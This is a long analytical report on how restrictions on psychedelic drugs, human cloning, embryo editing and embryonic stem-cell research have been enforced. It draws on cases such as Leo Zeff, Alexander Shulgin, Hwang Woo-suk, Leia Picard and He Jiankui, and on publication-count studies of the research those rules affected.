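Leo Zeff, a psychotherapist in Oakland, California, began using LSD with clients in the early 1960s, when therapists could still obtain it for research. California outlawed the drug in 1966, and Congress made possession a federal crime in 1968. Many therapists stopped using it, but Zeff continued in secret. Most of what outsiders know about him comes from conversations that the researcher Myron Stolaroff recorded and published in 1997 as *The Secret Chief*, nine years after Zeff died. The book called him "Jacob", and his real name appeared only in a 2004 edition.

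In 1977 the chemist Alexander Shulgin gave Zeff a sample of MDMA, which was not yet on any federal schedule. Zeff was close to retirement, but the drug impressed him so much that he kept working and introduced it to therapists around the country. The usual estimates, which nobody can verify, are that he treated about 3,000 people during his career and trained 150 therapists.

For eight years, therapists who could no longer lawfully use LSD had a legal substitute in MDMA, and the ban shifted part of their work to it. Most did not publish their results because they feared that publicity would bring a ban on MDMA too. The psychiatrist George Greer and the nurse Requa Tolbert were exceptions. They gave MDMA to 29 people in the early 1980s and published an account in 1986. The study had no control group, but other researchers could read and criticise it.

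The therapists had kept quiet about MDMA, but it became popular in nightclubs anyway, and the DEA put it into Schedule I as an emergency measure in 1985. Greer and several academics challenged the decision at a hearing. They could call therapists to testify, but they had hardly any published research and no controlled trial. The clinical experience persuaded the judge, who recommended Schedule III in 1986, but the head of the DEA rejected the recommendation. A federal appeals court found fault with the agency's reasoning, and the DEA put the drug back in Schedule I in 1988 with a revised explanation. A few good trials during the legal years might not have changed the outcome, but they would have given the therapists a much stronger case.

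Some therapists stopped using MDMA after 1985 and others continued underground. Nobody knows how many did each, so the law's effect on them can't be measured. There is little research on those who continue. William Brennan and colleagues interviewed about two dozen practitioners, some from lawful trials and some from the underground, for *A Qualitative Exploration of Relational Ethical Challenges and Practices in Psychedelic Healing* (2021). The interviews are useful for understanding the ethical problems that arise when a client is intoxicated for hours, including touch, sexual feelings and the therapist's own drug use. They can't show how many underground therapists exist, how often clients are harmed, or what careless practitioners do. People who agree to discuss their ethics with a researcher are probably more conscientious than those who refuse.

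### Shulgin's licensed laboratory

Unlike Zeff, Shulgin had a DEA registration, which let him hold Schedule I drugs for analysis. He had worked for Dow Chemical before setting up a laboratory behind his house near Berkeley, California. He advised the DEA, testified in drug cases and wrote a reference book on the drug laws that DEA staff used.

Shulgin's registration covered only part of his work. He also invented psychedelic compounds that were too new to be in any schedule, tried them on himself, and passed the interesting ones to his wife, Ann, and a small circle of friends. No ethics board or FDA reviewer approved these experiments. They became legally riskier in 1986, when Congress passed a law treating drugs closely similar to those in Schedule I or II as Schedule I drugs if they are intended for human consumption.

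In 1991 the Shulgins published *PiHKAL*, which combined a lightly disguised autobiography with instructions for making 179 compounds and notes on their effects. DEA agents searched Shulgin's laboratory in 1994 and found samples that strangers had mailed to him for testing, which his registration did not allow him to keep. He paid a $25,000 fine and gave up the registration, but was never tried.

Shulgin's admirers believe the agency was punishing him for the book. Two earlier inspections had found nothing seriously wrong, and an agency spokesman later told the *New York Times Magazine* that officials regarded his books as "cookbooks" for illegal drugs. But the violations were real, and an inspector could have objected to them at any time. The action ended his lawful access to scheduled drugs, but the information was still on sale in bookshops, and he published a second volume in 1997.

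Shulgin suffered more from the authorities than Zeff did, although Zeff's work with LSD was much more clearly illegal. Shulgin's registration had given the DEA his address, a right to inspect his lab and a penalty it could impose without persuading a jury. A licensing regime is hardest on the people who join it, which helps the authorities control them but also gives someone on the edge of the rules a reason not to apply.

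### Compounds from David Nichols's papers

David Nichols, a chemist at Purdue University in Indiana, worked well within the rules. He held the necessary registrations, worked mostly with rats and cells, and published in scientific journals. In 1978 he and Shulgin wrote the first published account of MDMA's effects in people, and he later made the DMT for Strassman's volunteers.

In a 2011 essay for *Nature*, *Legal highs: the dark side of medicinal chemistry*, Nichols described what happened to some of his other compounds. In the 1990s his laboratory studied one called MTA because its effects on serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, suggested a possible antidepressant. Rats responded to it much as they did to MDMA. Strangers read the laboratory's papers, made the drug and sold it as tablets called "flatliners". By 2002 six deaths had been linked to it. His group had never tested whether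 MTA was safe for humans because they never meant anyone to take it.

The producers did not need to be skilled pharmacologists, because they could learn from journal articles which compounds acted like popular illegal drugs. A businessman in Belgium told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2010 that he searched the scientific literature for products and found Nichols's work especially useful. Compounds missing from the schedules were often legal to sell. Governments eventually banned each one, and the producers moved on to the next.

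Drug laws control substances and places, so they could secure a vial in an Indiana safe but could not stop producers elsewhere from using the published result. Stricter licensing of Nichols's laboratory would have prevented the deaths only by preventing the research or its publication. The case also complicates the usual complaint that scheduling hinders research, because here lawful research supplied the underground market, and the bans that followed made lawful research harder. Legislators now sometimes ban whole chemical families before producers can start selling new variants. The fentanyl class covers thousands of chemicals, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the effects and medical value of many of them are unknown.

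### What secrecy did to safety

In September 2009 a doctor and psychotherapist in Berlin gave MDMA and other drugs to a group of clients in a secret session, with far more MDMA than he intended. Two men died and a third person fell into a coma. A court sentenced the doctor to four years and nine months in prison in 2010, and a higher court later ordered a partial retrial because the participants had taken the drugs willingly. The doctor had nobody to catch his mistake, whereas in a licensed trial a pharmacist prepares each dose and someone else checks it.

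Six years later, 29 people at a therapy seminar in Handeloh, in northern Germany, became severely intoxicated on 2C-E, one of the compounds in *PiHKAL*. All survived, but they were hallucinating and could not explain what they had taken, so the emergency doctors had to treat them without knowing the drug. A trial team records the substance and the dose so that doctors have this information in an emergency.

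Ibogaine's documented record is the worst. Some people use it to overcome opioid addiction, but it can disturb the heart's rhythm. A 2012 review by Kenneth Alper and colleagues in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* found 19 people who died within about three days of taking it between 1990 and 2008, outside the part of Africa where its use is traditional. Many had heart disease or had taken other drugs, which a careful clinic would screen for. Nobody knows how many people took ibogaine in those years, so the death rate is unknown.

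Much of this treatment takes place abroad rather than underground. Mexico does not restrict ibogaine as the United States does, and HMP Global Learning Network (2026) reports that American veterans are travelling for it at significant risk and cost. Their travel has also given American scientists a lawful way to study the drug. In 2024 researchers at Stanford University published results for 30 veterans with brain injuries whom they had assessed before and after treatment at a Mexican clinic. The men's depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress fell sharply. But people who cross a border for a last-resort treatment may expect to improve, and without a control group the study couldn't separate the effect of that expectation from the effect of the drug.

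Sexual abuse is harder to count than deaths. To complain, a client whom an underground therapist assaults has to admit to taking an illegal drug, and other clients may press her to protect the group. Abuse also happens in licensed research. In a Canadian trial of MDMA in 2015, two therapists had improper physical contact with a patient, and one later had a sexual relationship with her. But the trial had recorded its sessions on video, and the recordings supported the patient when she complained. In 2024 a journal retracted three papers that had used data from that site.

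### What hidden work contributed to science

Underground therapists preserved the skills of psychedelic therapy during the decades when lawful research had almost disappeared. Several people who designed or staffed the later trials had learned from therapists like Zeff, and those trials adopted features of his sessions, including long preparation, eyeshades, music and a therapist who mostly does not intervene. Shulgin and his friends described many compounds, and pharmacologists still consult those descriptions when choosing which compounds to study. MDMA would probably not have reached clinical trials when it did if Zeff had not persuaded so many therapists of its value.

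Underground therapists left behind mostly techniques and promising ideas, and few tested findings. None of them compared sessions with and without eyeshades, or MDMA-assisted therapy with the same hours of therapy alone. They saw clients improve but couldn't tell how many would have improved anyway, and they heard less from clients who left disappointed. Researchers who later used these methods in licensed trials often adopted them whole, without testing the separate parts.

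Underground practices have occasionally produced written accounts. In 2015 the British psychiatrist Ben Sessa and the German-born doctor Friederike Meckel Fischer described the secret group therapy that she had run in Zurich with MDMA, LSD and another of Shulgin's compounds. Police had arrested her in 2009, so she no longer had a reason to hide. The account relies on her records and her clients' recollections, and has no comparison group. If such accounts are usually published only after exposure, scientists will hear mainly from the practices that police discover.

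Licensed trials also have flaws. In August 2024 the FDA declined to approve MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder and asked for another large trial. Most patients in the existing trials could guess whether they had received the drug, which weakens any comparison with placebo. The investigators had also failed to record some of the drug's pleasurable effects, which matter for judging its potential for abuse. The FDA could identify these faults because the company had to submit its protocols and data, a kind of review that was not possible for Zeff's work.

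Underground therapy might have supplied better evidence about rare dangers than the trials did. If n people take a drug and none of them dies, the risk of death is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. In the two large MDMA trials, 99 people took the drug and none died, which rules out only a risk above about 3%. That is far too imprecise for a treatment that millions might want. An equally complete record of 3,000 clients with no deaths would have lowered the limit to 0.1%. Zeff may have treated that many, but he left no record that would allow the calculation.

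## Court and agency records: who has been charged and with what

Prosecutors have rarely charged anyone over cloning, embryo editing or research with scheduled drugs. When they have, the charges concerned practising medicine without a licence, misused research money or payments to women. None of the known convictions was for cloning a human or for a specific crime of implanting an edited embryo. The table lists the known prosecutions and the formal agency actions that ended without a trial.

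| Who | Country and year | Offence or rule | Outcome | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Shulgin, chemist | United States, 1994 | Terms of a DEA registration | $25,000 fine; gave up the registration; no trial | Published accounts |
| Clonaid | United States, 2001 | FDA review of human trials | Written promise not to attempt human cloning; no charge | Officials' statements to the press |
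| Hwang Woo-suk, cloning scientist | South Korea, charged 2006, final ruling 2014 | Fraud, embezzlement, breach of the bioethics law | Cleared of fraud; 18 months in prison, suspended, for the rest | Press reports on three courts |
| Leia Picard, fertility consultant, and her company | Canada, 2013 | Buying eggs, paying surrogates, taking money to arrange surrogacy | C$60,000 fine | Court documents and a police statement |
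| John Zhang, fertility doctor | United States, 2017 | FDA rules on trials, exports and marketing | Warning letter; no charge | The FDA's letter |
| He Jiankui and two colleagues | China, 2019 | Practising medicine illegally | Three years, two years, and 18 months suspended, with fines | State news agency; no published judgment |

The table lists cases found in press reports, official announcements and journal articles, and may be incomplete. It doesn't draw on searches of court records in Germany, France, Britain, Australia or the US states, or of the DEA's orders against researchers. It therefore can't show whether anyone has been charged under those countries' cloning offences or a US state's cloning law. Ye said in 2022 that no other country had ever had a case, which is some evidence that nobody had been charged, but Ye said it in passing, to explain why the purpose of China's new offence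 was hard to define.

Germany's Embryo Protection Act has reached the courts on other matters. In July 2010 the Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal of a Berlin fertility doctor who had tested embryos for genetic defects before transferring them. The doctor had reported himself to find out whether the Act allowed the testing.

### Hwang Woo-suk: eggs and research money

Hwang was a professor at Seoul National University when he claimed in papers from 2004 and 2005 to have taken stem cells from cloned human embryos. The university later discredited the claims. Prosecutors charged him in 2006 with fraud, embezzlement and bioethics violations, according to JURIST's *South Korea scientist found guilty of embezzlement and bioethics violations* (2009).

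On 26 October 2009 a Seoul court cleared Hwang of fraud but convicted him of the other offences and sentenced him to two years in prison, suspended for three. Cyranoski's *Woo Suk Hwang convicted, but not of fraud* reports that prosecutors had sought four years and that Hwang's supporters were pleased with the sentence. AP's *Conviction of disgraced SKorean scientist upheld* (2010) puts the embezzled research funds at $800,000.

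Both sides appealed. In December 2010 the Seoul High Court upheld most of the convictions but dropped one embezzlement count, involving about $100,000, for lack of evidence. It also cut the sentence to 18 months, suspended for two years, according to the news site SHINE. The Supreme Court confirmed this sentence in February 2014. It also upheld the fraud acquittal, as Akst noted in *Hwang Convictions Upheld*.

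Hwang's bioethics conviction concerned how he obtained eggs. He had reduced the medical fees of women who donated them, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, and the courts treated this as an illegal purchase.

Nobody charged Hwang with cloning, and it is hard to see how anyone could have. South Korea allowed research cloning under licence, and the government revoked Hwang's licence for stem cell research only after the scandal, according to Yoon in *Top court backs sacking of stem cell scientist Hwang*. His case is therefore weak evidence on whether a cloning ban can be enforced, but it shows that courts will convict a famous scientist under the rules on eggs and money, although the final ruling came eight years after the charges.

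The university dismissed him, and the country's Supreme Court later upheld the dismissal, but despite his punishment he went on cloning animals at a private foundation. Akst reports that in the month of that ruling, the US patent office approved a patent on the stem cell line at the centre of the fraud.

### Leia Picard: payments to donors and surrogates

Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act sets the same maximum penalty for buying eggs as for cloning a human. It also allows a simpler procedure for either offence, with a maximum of four years in prison and a C$250,000 fine. The first person prosecuted under the Act was a consultant who was not involved in cloning.

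Leia Picard ran Canadian Fertility Consultants, an Ontario agency for people who needed an egg donor or a surrogate mother. Canadian law allows egg donation and surrogacy but forbids paying donors or surrogates more than their expenses. Picard's company paid donors a flat C$5,000 and invented expenses to cover it, according to the medical journal CMAJ. Surrogates received about C$1,950 a month, with extra payments for a positive pregnancy test, for twins and for a caesarean. The company asked surrogates for receipts but often didn't open the envelopes.

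Complaints in 2011 started the investigation. The RCMP, Canada's federal police, searched premises in Ontario and British Columbia in early 2012 and seized computers and financial records. Picard faced 27 charges by the time of her first court proceedings. She kept working and planned a constitutional challenge to the Act, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *'Business has Boomed'*. She then pleaded guilty to three counts, and her company pleaded guilty to two of them, so no court ruled on the challenge.

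The third count arose from C$31,000 in referral fees. Hilary Neiman, an American lawyer, sent surrogates abroad to become pregnant, then looked for parents to take the babies and falsely told them that the original couple had backed out. Picard found parents on three occasions and said she knew nothing of the deception. Neiman and her associates went to jail in the United States.

The prosecutor called Picard's violations "long, systemic and deliberate", but the combined fine was only C$60,000, or 12% of the maximum for a single count. A fertility doctor in Ottawa nevertheless saw it as a warning to other clinics, though it may have been a confusing one. Health Canada had not yet issued regulations on which expenses an agency could repay, and none took effect until 2020. Prosecutors also never charged Picard over her ordinary consulting fees, although her work often involved finding surrogates,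 which left lawyers unsure what the ban on arranging surrogacy meant.

The Act was nine years old by then. Diane Allen, who led a patients' group, told CMAJ that the government had ignored evidence of wrongdoing for years. She suspected that it acted because Neiman's conviction would have made inaction embarrassing. If Allen is right, the absence of prosecutions before 2013 did not mean that people were obeying the Act. Similarly, an absence of prosecutions for cloning would not prove that people were obeying that ban, although violations would be much rarer and harder for a government to ignore.

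### China's Article 336-1

As of December 2026, no prosecution under China's 2021 offence appears to be public. The offence applies to human embryos and also to edited or cloned animal embryos placed in people, according to the wording quoted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

Li (2026), in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology*, discusses the difficulties of enforcing the offence and mentions no prosecution. Evidence is hard to collect because gene editing is highly specialised. Several departments share oversight, so all of them can miss a case, or two can punish the same conduct. In Li's survey of 1,080 people, only 12% of those with a high-school education or less had heard of the gene-edited babies, compared with 44% of the most educated. Patients who have never heard of the scandal may be less likely to recognise the crime and report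 it.

A prosecution could also attract little notice. *Chinese gene-editing scientists convicted of illegal medical practice* (JURIST, 2019) reports that He Jiankui's trial took place in a closed session. His case drew worldwide attention, and one against an unknown provincial clinic would receive far less.

In a more recent scandal, a six-year-old girl died after an experimental gene-editing treatment in Shanghai for a developmental disorder. Article 336-1 did not apply because the treatment did not involve an embryo. On 13 November 2026, city investigators announced the dismissal of two researchers, including the lead scientist, Qiu Zilong. Health officials ordered special inspections of similar trials, according to Caixin's *女童基因编辑死亡事件终局* (2026).

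A hostile commentary by 建设性意见 (2026), *人体基因编辑是大好事，但操作的这帮人太坏了*, says that the girl's family paid more than 4 million yuan towards the research and that the team privately took more than a million yuan in cash and gifts, including expensive liquor.

### Drug researchers and the DEA

Prosecutions of dealers and unregistered therapists provide little evidence of how the DEA treats scientists who have its permission. The only well-documented action against such a scientist is the one against Shulgin.

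The DEA rarely needs a criminal court to stop a registered researcher, because it can move to suspend or revoke the registration. The researcher can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. If the case ends in a final order, the DEA publishes the order. A count of the orders that concern researchers, which are mixed in with many about doctors and pharmacies, would miss anyone who, like Shulgin, gave up a registration under pressure, because a voluntary surrender doesn't lead to a final order.

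The DEA can also refuse permission at the outset. Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied in 2001 to grow marijuana for research. An administrative judge recommended approval in 2007, but the agency refused the application in 2009. The refusal kept Craker from doing the work, but no count of prosecutions would include him because he had broken no law. For a licensing regime, refusals and surrendered registrations are better measures of enforcement than convictions.

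### Why the charges concern licences and money

The simplest explanation is that prosecutors used the laws they had. In 2018, China had no law that specifically made it a crime to implant edited embryos, and the United States still has no such federal law. South Korea permitted the cloning research that Hwang claimed to have done.

These offences are also easier to prove. A register shows whether a doctor has a licence, and bank records show who paid whom. The Canadian police could build their case from seized computers and interviews with donors and surrogates. By contrast, to prove that a clinic implanted an edited embryo, prosecutors may need laboratory records, expert witnesses and DNA from a child whose parents don't want to cooperate.

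Payments are also much more common than attempts at cloning. An agency can pay hundreds of women over several years, and each of them may complain or talk to the police. There are too few cases to tell how much each explanation matters, and journalists may also have been more likely to cover cases that involved money.

Rules on licences and payments can make a ban easier to enforce, but they are an unreliable substitute for one, because a careful offender can hire a licensed doctor, make no improper payments and keep honest accounts.

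### Which cloning ban could be enforced

The US Justice Department considered the problem of proof in a written statement to a House hearing on 15 May 2002, when Congress was choosing between two kinds of cloning ban. The House had passed a bill against all human cloning. A rival Senate bill, S. 2439, would have allowed research cloning and banned only the transfer of a cloned embryo to a womb.

Bryant (2002) argued in *Testimony before house government reform committee on human cloning May 15, 2002* that police could enforce a general ban because nuclear transfer requires "certain visible steps and sophisticated equipment". Researchers would also need a great many eggs from women who were not trying to have a child themselves. Investigators could question the people involved and examine the physical evidence, much as they do with other crimes.

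A partial ban would be "problematic" because the act it forbids looks like ordinary medicine. Fertility clinics transfer embryos thousands of times a year, and an observer couldn't tell a cloned embryo from any other. Representative Dave Weldon read aloud a passage in which the department said police would have to impose "new and unprecedented scrutiny" on clinics (House Committee on Government Reform, *Medical Science and Bioethics*, 2003). The hearing's chairman, Mark Souder, added that a cloned pregnancy would be almost impossible to distinguish from a normal one. He asked whether the authorities would force the woman to have an abortion if they did discover one.

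Supporters of the general ban relied on this argument when they tried again in 2003. The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2003* (2003) warned that laboratories could stockpile cloned embryos and sell them without anyone knowing. On the House floor, Sue Myrick cited the Justice Department's testimony, according to the Congressional Record's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act of 2003* (2003).

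Opponents mostly argued that the bill would harm scientists and patients. Jim McGovern objected that it would jail scientists for research that might help people with Parkinson's disease or diabetes. Lloyd Doggett warned that a patient who went abroad for a treatment derived from cloning could become a criminal, since the bill also banned imports. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), one side said that a partial ban could not be enforced, and the other said that a full ban would obstruct medicine. Both claims could be true. The House rejected a partial ban and passed the full one, but it never became law.

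Weldon and Souder also had moral reasons for wanting a general ban, and Bryant called his own observations "necessarily tentative". The central point is still persuasive: where embryo research is lawful, as it was for He Jiankui, a team can develop its methods openly and has to hide only the final step.

But the statement was too optimistic about general bans. Fertility clinics already use micromanipulators to inject single sperm into eggs, and the same instruments are used to remove an egg's nucleus. A small cloning project inside such a clinic might be hard to notice. The best clue would probably be its large demand for eggs, but investigators would still have to know which clinic to visit.

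Congress also had the option of allowing embryo research under supervision. Britain licenses this research and inspects the laboratories, so a licensed team has to account for its embryos. This makes it harder to divert embryos from a lawful project, though it doesn't solve the problem of unlicensed clinics.

### What a low number of cases can mean

A country may have no prosecutions because people obey the law, because the authorities don't discover violations, or because prosecutors choose not to bring charges. The earlier formula for known cases needs one more factor to cover prosecutions. Let c be the chance that prosecutors charge a team the authorities have discovered, and let p now be the chance of discovery by the authorities. The expected number of prosecutions is then

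N × (1 − d) × p × c.

The invented examples below all start with 20 teams that would do the work if no law existed.

| Explanation | Deterred (d) | Discovered (p) | Charged (c) | Violations | Violations known to authorities | Prosecutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | 99% | 50% | 100% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weak detection | 50% | 1% | 100% | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reluctance to charge | 50% | 50% | 2% | 10 | 5 | 0.1 |

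In each of the three examples, the chance of seeing no prosecution is about 90%. The law works almost perfectly in the first example but fails to stop half the teams in the other two.

Officials' reluctance to prosecute should be the easiest explanation to check, because researchers could compare the complaints and referrals an agency receives with the charges that follow. One American bill that would have permitted research cloning included a similar check, in which Congress's auditors would review how the Attorney General had enforced the law. The Canadian government's alleged inaction before 2013 and the FDA's decision to send John Zhang a letter both fit this explanation. Prosecutors may also avoid a case they could lose. In 2003 the House Judiciary Committee described the FDA's authority over cloning as "unclear", and a defence lawyer could have used that uncertainty to challenge a prosecution.

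Obedience is hard to distinguish from weak detection, because both leave the authorities with almost no records. Random inspections would help if inspectors compared each clinic's embryo records with the contents of its freezers. If a large sample turned up no violations, obedience would be the better explanation. Evidence that clinics had abandoned plans, for example after receiving legal advice, would also support it.

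None of the known cases, except possibly Shulgin's, began with a routine inspection, which suggests that detection is weak. Boisselier and Zhang publicised their own projects. A former colleague of Hwang's went to television journalists, a reporter found He Jiankui's clinical trial in a public register, and complaints led the police to Picard.

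## Publication counts, migration and surveys: what happened to lawful research

Court and agency records cover the few people who broke a rule. Researchers have used publication counts, job changes and surveys to measure how restrictions affected scientists who obeyed the rules. Most of this work concerns psychedelic drugs and human embryonic stem cells. Neither field is a clean test of a criminal ban, because American law allowed psychedelic research under licence and restricted stem-cell research mainly through its funding.

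### The rise and fall of psychedelic research

American scientists began giving LSD to people in 1949, according to Bonson (2017) in *Regulation of human research with LSD in the United States (1949-1987)*. *The Therapeutic Potential of Psychedelics in Treating Substance Use Disorders* reports that the early period, up to about 1970, produced more than a thousand publications on the treatment of over 40,000 people. That is an average of at least 50 papers a year over two decades.

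*Psychedelic Research and the Need for Transparency* searched the Web of Science, a database of journals, for the names of psychedelic drugs. Publications grew in the 1950s and 1960s and then stayed low for decades, which the article attributes to prohibition. But a keyword search can't show when research on people stopped, because it also counts animal experiments, which continued throughout. The table dates the main changes in research on people, mostly in the United States.

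| Years | Human research | Law and supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1949–1962 | Grows to dozens of papers a year | The manufacturer, Sandoz, supplies LSD largely at its own discretion |
| 1963–1965 | Continues with fewer investigators | Anyone sponsoring a drug trial must file detailed plans with the FDA |
| 1965–1966 | Many projects end | Sandoz stops supplying LSD; Congress restricts its manufacture and sale |
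| 1966–1970 | Scientists publish six randomised trials of LSD for alcoholism | California, then Congress, makes possession a crime; Congress creates Schedule I in 1970 |
| 1971–1977 | A few teams continue, chiefly in Maryland | Schedule I |
| 1978–1989 | Almost none | Schedule I |
| 1990–2005 | A few small studies, starting with DMT | Schedule I |
| 2006 onwards | Rapid growth; by 2023 the US trial register lists more than 100 trials of psilocybin | Schedule I, with simpler registration from 2025 |

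The decline began several years before Schedule I existed, so the 1970 law can't have started it. Earlier criminal laws could have contributed, but they arrived at almost the same time as Sandoz's withdrawal.

### Disputed causes

The historian Matthew Oram puts much of the blame on the 1962 drug-testing law, which Congress passed after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children. The law required manufacturers to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked. In *Efficacy and enlightenment*, Oram argues that LSD psychotherapy suited such trials poorly. Therapists used the drug to intensify a psychological treatment, so the result depended on the therapist, the preparation and the room as well as the dose. A trial that standardised all of these could test something the therapists did not recognise as their method. Patients also knew within an hour whether they had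 received LSD or a placebo.

In *Why was early therapeutic research on psychedelic drugs abandoned?*, the drug policy researcher Wayne Hall argues that the research was abandoned for several reasons that worked together, including the tighter regulation of all drug research. He rejects the popular view that President Nixon's "War on Drugs" was the main reason. Sandoz also had little to gain from supplying LSD, because its patent had expired in 1963 and recreational use was bringing the company bad publicity.

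Poor results were another reason to stop. According to *History, Hype, and Responsible Psychedelic Medicine*, early studies found large benefits that later, better-controlled studies did not reproduce. Bonson found that many investigators in the 1960s did not meet scientific standards or federal requirements, and regards their work as pilot data.

Nutt considers drug law far more important. He argues that LSD's Schedule 1 status made research almost impossible, and that this is why nobody developed it as a treatment for alcoholism, even though a later analysis of the six trials found a benefit as large as that of any current treatment. In those trials, 59% of the patients who received LSD had improved at the first follow-up, compared with 38% of the others. This is good evidence that scientists abandoned a promising treatment, but weaker evidence that drug law was the reason. Most of the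 trials were too small to be convincing on their own, and several of the investigators had concluded that LSD did not help.

Nutt's more recent example is ketamine, an anaesthetic that also relieves depression but can damage the bladder. Chemists were looking for safer, similar compounds when one or two of these appeared on the recreational market. British ministers then put hundreds of similar compounds in Schedule 1, which Nutt says effectively ended the search, while research on ketamine itself continued under lighter rules. The dates fit the claim that the law stopped research much better in this case than they do for LSD in the 1960s.

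Drug law alone does not explain the revival of human research. Rick Strassman gave DMT to his first volunteers in 1990, when the drug was still in Schedule I and the rules were much as they had been in 1970. In *Human hallucinogenic drug research in the United States* (1991), he wrote that regulatory hurdles had discouraged others from trying, but that a persistent applicant could win approval. The difference around 1990 was that someone persisted, the FDA was willing to consider the application, and private donors soon began to pay for more studies. Animal research supports the same conclusion. Scientists who gave LSD to rats also needed a Schedule I registration, yet that work never stopped.

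Most likely, the 1962 law, Sandoz's withdrawal and disappointing trials began the decline, and scheduling then helped keep the field small by adding cost and stigma to work that already had no commercial sponsor. How much scheduling prolonged the gap is unknown.

### The length of the gap

The interruption in human studies was shorter in most places than the 50-year obstacle to research that Nutt describes. A research centre in Maryland gave a patient psilocybin in 1977, and Strassman's first session followed 13 years later. Hall (2022), in *The 21st century revival of therapeutic research*, similarly dates the abandonment of research to the end of the 1970s and its revival to the 1990s.

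Strassman was studying DMT's effects on healthy people, not testing it as a treatment. American doctors did not test psilocybin as a treatment again until about 2001, in a small study of obsessive-compulsive disorder. The gap in American treatment research was therefore nearer 25 years. Nutt's figure fits British research on LSD, which his own group was the first to resume. The work hardly stopped in continental Europe, where a psychiatrist in Göttingen used psychedelics with patients into the 1980s and Switzerland let a few doctors treat patients with LSD and MDMA from 1988 to 1993.

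### The American limit on stem-cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998, with money from the company Geron, because federal grants could not pay for research that destroyed embryos. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support work on cell lines (self-renewing laboratory cultures) that already existed, but not on any created later.

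The American policy barred only federal funding. Scientists with private or state money could still lawfully create new embryonic stem cell lines in most states, so the American studies bear only indirectly on what a criminal law would do. The policy also brought the first federal grants for research on human embryonic stem cells, and was restrictive mainly compared with what scientists had expected and what some other countries allowed.

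*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the policy's effect by counting later papers that cited 16 important early articles on these cells. For comparison, it used 51 articles on RNA interference (RNAi), a way of silencing genes. American laboratories had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, no government restricted RNAi, and a laboratory could not easily switch between the two fields.

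The logic of the estimate is a comparison of ratios. Let U be the yearly number of citing papers from the United States and F the number from other countries. For each field, calculate

R = (U after ÷ U before) ÷ (F after ÷ F before).

The estimated effect is R for stem cells divided by R for RNAi. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American stem-cell papers doubled while foreign ones quadrupled, so R is 0.5. If American RNAi papers tripled while foreign ones quadrupled, R for RNAi is 0.75. The estimated effect is then 0.5/0.75, or 0.67, meaning American stem-cell output would be a third lower than if it had followed the RNAi trend. Furman and colleagues used a regression that also adjusted for the year and for the age of each cited article.

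| Period | American output compared with the prediction |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The figure for 2001 should be treated with caution, because papers in this field take six months to a year to appear, and most of those published that year reported work done before August. Furman and colleagues attribute that year's fall to uncertainty after the November 2000 presidential election, but the publication delay also left little time for the election to affect these papers, so some of the fall may have had another cause.

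Over the whole period, output fell by about 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% at other institutions, and only the top universities recovered almost completely. These universities could attract private money more easily. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. It had to keep the work physically separate from anything federal grants paid for, and several professors ran two laboratories. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001.

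Some researchers did not think a second laboratory was worth the trouble. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his "effort in this field" because of the time and money it took. Gage did not leave the field or the country, so a count of departures would not show the effect on his work.

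### How far America fell behind

For *An international gap in human ES cell research*, Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) read the 1,392 articles their search found from late 1998 to the end of 2004. Only 132 reported using human embryonic stem cells or creating new lines, so a keyword count alone would have greatly overstated the amount of research. The American share of the research fell from a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity.

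Owen-Smith and McCormick found no sign that Americans were avoiding the field. Of the 24 institutions that published their first such paper in 2003, 11 were American, as were 21 of the 50 that did so in 2004. American papers also appeared in more influential journals on average. But they did not compare the field with any other, so the falling American share could partly reflect the general growth of science in other countries.

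A later and much larger count, *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), reached the more positive conclusion that the 2001 policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. It covered 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. American scientists accounted for 34% of them, the same as their share of RNAi papers and slightly more than their share of other stem-cell research.

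This conflicts less with Furman's result than it seems. Scientists published only 42 of the 1,847 papers in the first five years, so a severe American shortfall in 2002 would barely change the total for the decade. Both teams found an early lag followed by a recovery. The American share also depends on how papers are counted. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research* describes a study that assigned each paper to the lead scientist's country and found an American share of 36% for embryonic stem cells and 47% for RNAi. Vakili and colleagues instead credited every country with an author on the paper, which favours a country whose scientists collaborate abroad to get around a restriction.

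State money helped in the later years. Publications rose sharply after about 2007 in the five states that had begun funding the research in 2005 or 2006, and fell in states that never funded it. But state grants can't explain the start of the national recovery in 2004, because New Jersey awarded the first ones in December 2005.

The 2001 policy reduced the research it targeted. Moon and Cho, whose 2014 analysis Vakili and colleagues discuss, found that the American share of research on creating new cell lines was about 6% lower than expected from the country's overall performance in the field. Countries with permissive rules increased their share of that work, especially between 2002 and 2005.

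### Countries with legal restrictions and the German Stem Cell Act

Vakili and colleagues also compared 10 countries that constrained embryonic stem-cell research, usually by law, with 34 that had more flexible rules. These figures come closest to a test of criminal law. The table gives shares of the world's papers.

| Country or group | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNAi | Rules during most of the period |
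|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% | Limit on federal funding |
| Britain | 8% | 6% | 6% | Licences available |
| Germany | 4% | 8% | 7% | No new lines; permit needed to import older ones |
| Japan | 4% | 9% | 10% | Permitted, with slow approval |
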